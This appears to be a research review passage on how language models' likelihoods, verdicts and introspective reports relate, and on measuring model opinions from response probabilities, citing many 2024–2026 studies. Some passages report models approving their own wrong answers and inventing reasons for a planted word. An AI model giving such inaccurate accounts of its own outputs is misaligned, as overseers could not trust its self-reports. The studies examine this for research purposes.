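
### Losing the answer at the first token

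Some correct answers have a low likelihood because of a single token. If a model assigns a probability of 0.001 to the first token and 0.95 to the rest of the answer given that token, the answer's log-likelihood is −6.96 nats, of which the rest contributes only −0.05.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. They tested 16 open models with up to 72 billion parameters and excluded one-token answers. In English, the hint corrected 40 to 50% of errors in all but the three least accurate models. It corrected about two thirds of errors where the model had ranked the right first token second to fifth, and under a third where the model had ranked it below 1,000th. A random first token lowered accuracy, so the gain did not come simply from starting the answer for the model.

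The first token gives away part of the answer, so Sok and colleagues compared right beginnings with wrong ones that were for the same type of answer and had been equally probable at the start. The models still continued the right beginnings more confidently. But when the researchers tried different first characters without using the right answer, accuracy hardly improved, because this extra confidence was too weak to overcome the models' preference for their own wrong beginnings.

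In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it when given the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. They count it as known only if the model usually answers each of four questions about it correctly, two in each direction. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they could not recall 25 to 33%. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a single success is enough to count a fact as encoded, while the model must pass all four questions for it to count as known.

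Another of their results does not depend on those definitions. Models had more trouble answering questions that reversed the order of the source text, such as which band played its first concert at the Boardwalk club (Oasis), but in multiple-choice tests they recognized the answers to these questions as well as to the others. Calderon and colleagues suggest that, in the right context, models may express some of the knowledge that seems accessible only through their internal states. When models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly.

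### How the gap develops

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three gaps between producing and verifying. The factual gap is the difference between recalling a fact and recognizing it. The computational gap arises when a solution is easier to check than to find, as with the Hamiltonian cycles in the section on preference training. The aesthetic gap is the ability to recognize good writing without being able to match it. Davidson et al. studied the factual gap because it is the only one that can easily be traced to particular training texts.

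Researchers invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. The models learned to verify the facts first, and for a time their verdicts were well above chance while they could produce almost none of the answers. When training continued on unrelated facts, the models quickly lost the ability to produce the invented ones and more slowly lost the ability to verify them. This may be partly because verification only requires choosing between two responses, while production requires finding one particular string among all possible ones.

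Davidson and colleagues then replaced the answer to each fact and trained the models on the new one. The models switched to producing the new answer, but when asked, they accepted both. So a model's verdict is not always a better guide than its likelihood. After an update, the model still says Yes to the old answer, even though it now gives that answer a low likelihood.

They found a similar gap in commercial models. With little reasoning, GPT 5.4 gave the correct final score for 50% of the NBA games it was asked about from around 2013. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones, so it would both accept the right score and reject a wrong one for about 70% of games (0.80 × 0.88).

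These percentages are not directly comparable, because guessing is right half the time on a yes/no question but almost never produces the correct final score. The model's verdicts can also be less accurate than always saying Yes. If only one in ten of the scores that people ask about is wrong, the model would judge 81% of them correctly (0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.88), while always saying Yes would be right 90% of the time. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract this baseline in their measure.

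### Verdicts on very hard questions

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) built *UQ*, a collection of 500 questions from online forums that nobody there had answered, so they needed a way to check answers without a key. They first tested models on 500 very hard exam questions with known answers. As models became more capable, they improved faster at judging other models' answers than at answering the questions themselves. OpenAI's o3 answered 20% of the questions correctly and judged 65% of the answers correctly. But most of the answers were wrong, so rejecting all of them would have been right more than 65% of the time.

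Acceptance rates for right and wrong answers are more informative. The pipelines check each answer with three kinds of question, each repeated several times, and accept it only if every verdict is favorable. The table shows the rates for 500 answers to these questions, with about 13% of the answers being right. The last column is calculated from the precision and recall that Nie and colleagues report.

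| Validator | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked once | 91% | 89% |
| o3, asked once | 78% | 45% |
| o3, pipeline | 34% | 11% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, pipeline | 25% | 6% |

Claude's verdict was almost worthless on these questions, and o3's was useful but lenient. The strictest pipeline filtered out most of the wrong answers but also three quarters of the right ones, and only 40% of the answers it accepted were right. People checked 91 answers that a pipeline of this kind had accepted for the unsolved questions, and found that ten were correct.

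Several models also overrated their own answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated its own answers more than those of other models, and OpenAI's models overrated one another's. The preference for familiar text described earlier may partly explain this.

Another reason is that a model is worse at noticing its own mistakes than those of other models. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how hard each error was to spot, all six models were more likely to accept their own errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At these ratios, a model that accepted 40% of other models' errors would accept about 61 to 85% of its own.

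The effect is less clear in mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at finding errors in its own solutions than in those of other models. But GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's errors, so those errors may have been subtle. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* likewise attributes a model's tendency to approve its own wrong answers to the difficulty of judging them. The tendency disappeared when the researchers showed the model clearly wrong answers that it had not written.

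A model's likelihood and verdict can also agree because both reflect the same error. A model that has learned a misconception will tend to write the wrong answer and then accept it. Getting better at answering also doesn't guarantee better verdicts. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training models only to solve problems did little to improve their ability to check solutions, and sometimes made it worse.

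### A word the model disowns

A model can also judge whether it meant to say something. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this at Anthropic with the company's Claude models. He showed a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and inserted a random word as its reply. He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models typically called it an accident.

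To do this, a model has to estimate how likely it was to produce the word. It could recompute this from the text, or it could use what it had computed before the word appeared. To tell these apart, Lindsey recorded the model's internal state when it was about to talk about a given word, and subtracted its average state for other words. The difference represents the concept. He then added this difference to the model's internal state while it was reading the sentence, before the planted word.

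Adding the concept of the planted word to Claude Opus 4.1's internal state before the word appeared made the model disown the word less often and sometimes make up a reason for having chosen it. The effect was strongest in layers slightly past the middle of the network. Adding a different word's concept, or adding the right concept after the planted word, did not have the same effect. Whether the model disowned the word therefore depended partly on its state before the word appeared, not only on the text.

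This seems to conflict with Song and colleagues' finding that models' judgments about sentences reveal nothing specific to their own probabilities. But noticing a random word in one's own reply is much easier than reporting small differences in probability between two reasonable sentences. The studies also used different models with different training. Macar, Yang and colleagues found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that models detect injected concepts best when playing the assistant role they learned in post-training.

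A model's sense of having meant a word is also different from a judgment that the word is correct, since there is no correct word to come to mind. The experiment changed the model's verdict without giving it any better reason for the word. The explanations it then offered are not evidence of why it accepted the word. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a similar weakness in large open models. These could often tell that a concept had been injected but not which one, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple".

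## Reading opinions and values from response probabilities

Researchers often study a language model's opinions by comparing the probabilities it gives to different answers to a question, such as whether a government may restrict movement after a hurricane. Opinion questions have no answer key, so researchers can't check whether the most probable answers are right, as they can with factual questions. They can therefore mistake a model's habit of choosing the letter A, or of preferring common phrases, for an opinion.

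### Labels and whole replies

In label scoring, the researcher labels each option with a letter or number and compares the model's probabilities for those labels as the next token. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) used this method to simulate survey answers from people in 59 countries. They requested the 20 most probable tokens, kept the valid option letters and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one.

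If the labels are points on a scale, the researcher can also average them, weighted by probability. Suppose a model gives the digits 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.02, 0.18, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.05, which add up to 0.80. Rescaled to add up to 1, they give an average rating of 3.16. This average ignores the other 0.20, which may belong to openings such as "As an AI".

In reply scoring, the researcher writes complete answers and compares the likelihoods the model assigns them, usually with a correction for length. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) scored the possible answers to questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. It rescaled the scores for each question to add up to 100% and averaged them over paraphrases of the question.

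Label scoring is like asking the model for a judgment, because the prompt lists the options and the model has to pick one. Reply scoring measures how likely the model is to produce particular sentences, so wording, length and fluency affect it in the same ways they affect scores for factual answers.

### Ratings and written replies on human rights

*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi et al., 2026) compared label scoring with free text in eleven models. GPT-4.1 wrote 144 scenarios in which a government limits one of 24 rights, such as by requiring three months of community service from everyone who finishes their education. The researchers used each scenario in eight languages.

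For the scale, each model rated the action's acceptability with a single digit from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). Samway and colleagues had access to the digit probabilities for six of the models and estimated them from ten sampled answers for the other five. For the free text, each model wrote five replies of up to a paragraph, and GPT-4.1 rated each reply on the same scale. On 100 replies, GPT-4.1 agreed exactly with one human rater 80% of the time and with another 62% of the time. The two human raters agreed with each other 56% of the time.

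For Llama 3.3 70B, the two formats gave widely different distributions in every language, but for two Qwen models the distributions were similar. In free text, the models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on political and civil ones. They also tended to accept limits more readily after natural disasters, and in Chinese and Hindi.

Samway and colleagues also had four graduate students rate 20 of the scenarios. Nine models differed significantly from the students in free text and none did on the scale, but the free-text comparison may have had more data. The published averages are consistent with five judged replies per scenario in free text and one whole-number rating per scenario on the scale. The result doesn't show that the scale brings out more human opinions, because three models were further from the students on the scale than in free text.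 One of them, Mistral Medium 3, was 0.39 points above the students on the scale, which was not significant, and 0.28 points above them in free text, which was.

Treating the digit probabilities as an opinion assumes that the model applies the scale's definitions, doesn't favor certain digits for other reasons, and would give an explanation that matches its digit. The free text tests the last assumption, which was false for some models. Averaging the digits can also produce an answer the model would never give. If it assigns a probability of 0.5 each to 2 and 4, the average is 3, which the scale defines as neutral.

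### Beliefs instilled by training

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used reply scoring as their main method in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They started from a psychotherapy theory that a core belief about oneself, such as being incapable, shapes how a person reacts, copes and explains events. They trained six versions of each of ten open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, one version for each of six beliefs (worthless, unlovable, incapable and the three opposites). The training data for each version was about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, all written from that version's belief.

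The test had 96 situations, each with six first-person replies, one for each belief. Wu and colleagues took the reply with the highest per-token average as the model's choice, so the models did not write any text. Nine clinically trained raters, who were not told which belief each reply stood for, identified the belief correctly 79.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% expected from guessing.

The main analysis used five kinds of question that the training had not covered, such as why an event happened or what the person would do next. Before training, no belief dominated a model's choices, and in six of the ten models the most common choice changed with the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. After training, the models chose the trained belief on 31 to 41% of these questions, up from an average of 16.7%.

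The change in likelihood over training is better evidence than the ranking before or after it. Suppose the reply "I knew I'd mess this up" averages −2.9 nats per token before training and −2.3 after, while "I can sort this out" goes from −2.4 to −2.5. Before training, the model seems confident because the second reply scores higher, but the first may have scored lower only because its wording is rarer. Each reply has the same tokens before and after training, so subtracting its earlier score from its later one removes any fixed penalty for wording. The first reply has gained 0.7 nats per token relative to the second. The implicit reward in preference training relies on a similar subtraction.

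Comparing a model before and after training cancels out only the influences that training leaves unchanged, and training can also change a model's style. Wu and colleagues therefore trained versions of three models on emotionally neutral replies to the same events. These versions chose "worthy" replies 14 to 24 points more often than before, despite not being trained on that belief. In every comparison, the versions trained on a belief still chose replies expressing it more often than the neutral versions did. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift was also larger for the third of items whose matching replies most resembled the training text (39 points) than for the third whose replies least resembled it (15 points).

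Frequency correction weakened the result much more. Wu and colleagues subtracted each reply's score after the neutral prompt "Say something." from its score in the situation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift fell from more than 20 points to 6.1 and no longer clearly favored the trained belief over others of the same tone. Training had mostly made certain replies more likely in any situation. Wu and colleagues conclude that the belief is largely independent of the situation, as a general belief about oneself might be. But a model that had only learned to talk in a certain way could produce the same pattern.

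### Favorite labels

*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) measured how strongly 12 open models favor particular labels. The questions had right answers spread evenly across the labels, so an accurate model would use each label equally often. On yes/no questions, the models leaned towards No. When labeling the relation between two sentences as 0, 1 or 2, most of them strongly favored 1. Larger and instruction-tuned models were usually less biased.

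The correction averages each label's log-probability over about 100 questions, chosen so that each label is the right answer equally often, then subtracts that average from the label's score on new questions. On a set of reading comprehension questions, this raised the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B from 59.0% to 87.9%.

This correction doesn't work for opinion questions. If a model chooses "agree" for 80 of 100 statements, it may favor the word or it may agree with the statements, and subtracting the average removes both the bias and the opinion. Borrowing a correction from factual questions doesn't solve the problem either. Bhatt and Ivanova found that a correction kept at least 80% of its benefit in only 22% of transfers to another dataset and 10% of transfers to another model or prompt.

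Asking with the options in both orders and averaging the results partly corrects for position bias. Suppose a model's opinion contributes 0.4 to its log-odds for one option, and position adds 1.5 when that option comes first and subtracts 1.5 when it comes second. The log-odds are then 1.9 and −1.1, and the bias cancels in their average, which is 0.4.

Averaging the probabilities instead gives 56%, whereas the opinion alone would give 60%. With a bias of 4, the average is 51%, so a strong bias can make a real preference look like indifference. This may partly explain a finding from earlier work, cited in *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), that adjusting for order and labels moves survey answers towards an even split.

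Swapping the order of the answer options does not remove a model's tendency to agree with any statement, because the model still favors "agree" in either position. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), which tests models' political views, adds free-text replies partly for this reason.

### Conclusions that depend on the scoring method

*Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation* (Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares five methods on the same questions about irony, metaphor and other indirect language. The methods were label scoring, reply scoring, written answers, ratings of each option, and the similarity between the model's representations of the question and the option. Label scoring worked best for three of the four models, and written answers worked best for the fourth. For one GPT-3 model, the best method varied with the kind of question.

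These questions had right answers, so it was clear which method worked better. A researcher studying opinions can't compare methods this way and may unintentionally settle on the one that gives the expected result. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest committing to an analysis in advance.

Wu and colleagues' results also depended on the method. They gave two of their trained models standard questionnaires about self-esteem, loneliness and confidence in one's abilities, and measured the probability the models assigned to each rating point. If training had instilled specific beliefs, each pair of opposite beliefs should have changed the answers most on the matching questionnaire. This happened for none of the three pairs in Llama 3.1 8B and for one in Qwen3-8B. With a likelihood-based method they added later, it happened for two of the three pairs in both models.

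*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods on 206 questions from the World Values Survey, while varying the prompt, the order of the options and their labels. The first method used label probabilities, and the second used ten written answers per question. The third used the perplexity of full answers such as "A. Strongly agree", giving each answer a share inversely proportional to its perplexity. All three methods were sensitive to the changes. Perplexity was the least sensitive on average, though this does not necessarily make it the most informative.

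Some of that stability may come from the formula. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.8 and "B" 0.2, and each full answer has three more tokens that are certain given the letter. Perplexity averages over all four tokens, which shrinks the ratio between the answers from 4 to about 1.4, so the shares become 59% and 41%. If the model reverses its choice, the first answer's share falls from 59% to 41% instead of from 80% to 20%. Shen and colleagues point out that a method that always gave every option the same share would be perfectly stable but uninformative.

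### When the first token and the written answer disagree

*Look at the Text* (2024) explains that label probabilities suited older models, which followed instructions poorly and often produced hard-to-interpret text. Chat models usually answer in sentences. Suppose a chat model's first token is "As" with probability 0.60, "Sure" with 0.30, "C" with 0.05 and "A" with 0.03. Label scoring records C because it is the most likely label, but the model would rarely start with C and might well choose A after writing "Sure, my answer is".

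In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave models 414 survey questions about public issues and compared the most probable label at the first token with the answer in the text that each model went on to write. The two disagreed 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. Refusals caused much but not all of the disagreement.

Showing the format with a sample question made the problem worse for most models. When the sample ended in "Answer: C", label scoring picked C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, while the written answers were spread more evenly. For five of six models, shuffling the options also changed the written answers less than the label scores.

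More recent results are mixed. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B wrote its most probable rating for 95 to 99% of items, while OLMo did so for as few as 58%. Some of that gap arises because a number can take several tokens, and the most probable first token is not always the start of the most probable number. Jian and colleagues found that label probabilities closely matched repeated written answers on their fixed-option questions.

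Researchers can also reduce the mismatch. *Represented but misread* (2026), which asks models whether a person or an AI wrote a text, adds up the probabilities of each answer spelled with and without a leading space. Shen and colleagues found that switching between "A" with and without the space could change more than half of a model's answers. *Represented but misread* also excludes conditions from its main comparisons if the two answers together get less than 30% of the probability.

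For models that reason before answering, *Represented but misread* inserts an empty reasoning section so that the next token is the answer. This gives the answer's probability directly, but it measures a snap judgment that the model might revise if it reasoned.

### Whose opinion is it?

A sentence can be probable because a character would say it. Suppose a base model continues an online discussion and assigns a 70% chance to the next writer supporting a policy. If supporters praise the policy 90% of the time and opponents 10% of the time, the probability of praise is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. That figure reflects a guess about who is writing and would be the same whatever view the model might express if asked.

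Survey researchers sometimes deliberately have a model answer as someone else. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of real American and German voters and used several methods, including label scoring, to predict how each voter would answer. A high probability for "Trump" after such a description shouldn't be read as the model's own choice. Other researchers use the same calculation to find a model's opinions, but leaving out the description doesn't guarantee that the model answers as itself.

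In Wu and colleagues' main test, the system prompt told the model that it was an ordinary person talking with a counselor. With a standard assistant prompt or no system prompt, the shift was 44% to 88% as large, so part of it depended on the model playing that character. Wu and colleagues also trained three models on the same reactions presented as the thoughts of someone called Sam. The models' choices still shifted by 15 to 17 points, compared with 19 to 22 points after training on first-person replies. Judgments about the model itself, about Sam, and about a person who never appeared in training changed by similar amounts. The models may therefore have learned something about how people think in general, not only about themselves.

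The same words from the same speaker can express a belief on one occasion and not on another. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) illustrates this with a fictional speaker, Robin, who sometimes asserts a sentence and sometimes reads it aloud, says it to tease someone or misspeaks. Most of the models tested did not treat a sentence as sayable just because it was true. They probably modeled a speaker who asserts what she believes, even when it goes against her evidence. Likelihood alone doesn't show which kind of speech a model is predicting.

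The opinions a model expresses in free text also depend on its assigned role. Samway and colleagues told models to act as defenders of either individual rights or government authority. In English, this changed the average rating of their written replies by 3.10 points, out of a possible 4. When told to defend authority, Gemma 3 27B went from mostly rejecting restrictions on rights to accepting nearly all of them, while Claude Sonnet 4's replies still averaged only 2.4. Repeating a test with several roles shows how much of an apparent opinion depends on the role.

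### Likelihoods, questions and behavior

One argument for using likelihoods is that they show weak preferences that a few written answers would miss. If one of two answers has a probability of 10%, it won't appear in any of five samples 59% of the time. Shen and colleagues note that lowering the temperature to 0.7 raises this to 81%. Likelihoods also work for base models that can't follow a request for an opinion, and they take little compute, which matters in a study like Jian and colleagues', with 2,420 population groups.

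Reply scoring also doesn't require the model to describe itself. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) show how such self-descriptions can mislead. They had eight chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters hold ten-turn conversations. After each reply, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was, and averaged the digits, weighting each by its probability. They compared these ratings with probe estimates of the same states, based on the network's internal activity before and after the question.

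Asking the question moved the probe readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did asking how long the previous reply had been. Where ratings and probe readings clearly rose and fell together, readings taken before the question explained 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, and readings taken after it explained 13.6%. The ratings also changed little when the question was about the user instead of the model. These results concern moods, not political or moral opinions, but they apply to scale-point scoring as well as to written self-reports, because Martorell and Bianchi computed the ratings from digit probabilities.

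The argument for asking a model its opinions, rather than reading them from response probabilities, is that people encounter those opinions in what it writes. Written answers can also express degrees of preference. In Ahnert and colleagues' study of 32 million simulated answers, models matched the opinions of population groups most closely when they wrote out a percentage for each option. For individual voters, restricting the model to writing one of the valid options generally worked best.

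In larger models, written choices were also more consistent than first-token probabilities. Ahnert and colleagues reversed the order of the options and switched between full text and letters, then used a version of kappa, where 0 is chance, to measure how well the answers agreed. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 for first-token probabilities and 0.74 for written choices. The study measured how well models predict people, so it doesn't settle which method best reveals a model's own opinion.

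Behavior would be a stronger test than ratings or likelihoods, but studies often measure it with these same methods. Shen and colleagues described situations such as a spouse's proposal to move elderly parents into the home, and had models rate possible responses rather than act on them. The ratings usually correlated at only 0.1 to 0.3 with the values the same models had expressed on the survey.

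Wu and colleagues added "I don't know" as an option to factual questions. Models trained to believe they were incapable gave this option 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as models trained to believe they were capable, even on questions that both versions could answer correctly. The option had not appeared as a quiz answer in the training situations, so this is evidence that the effect extends beyond the trained reactions. But the measurement is again the probability of a fixed reply. Letting both versions answer freely and counting how often each declined would test whether the belief changes what the models do.
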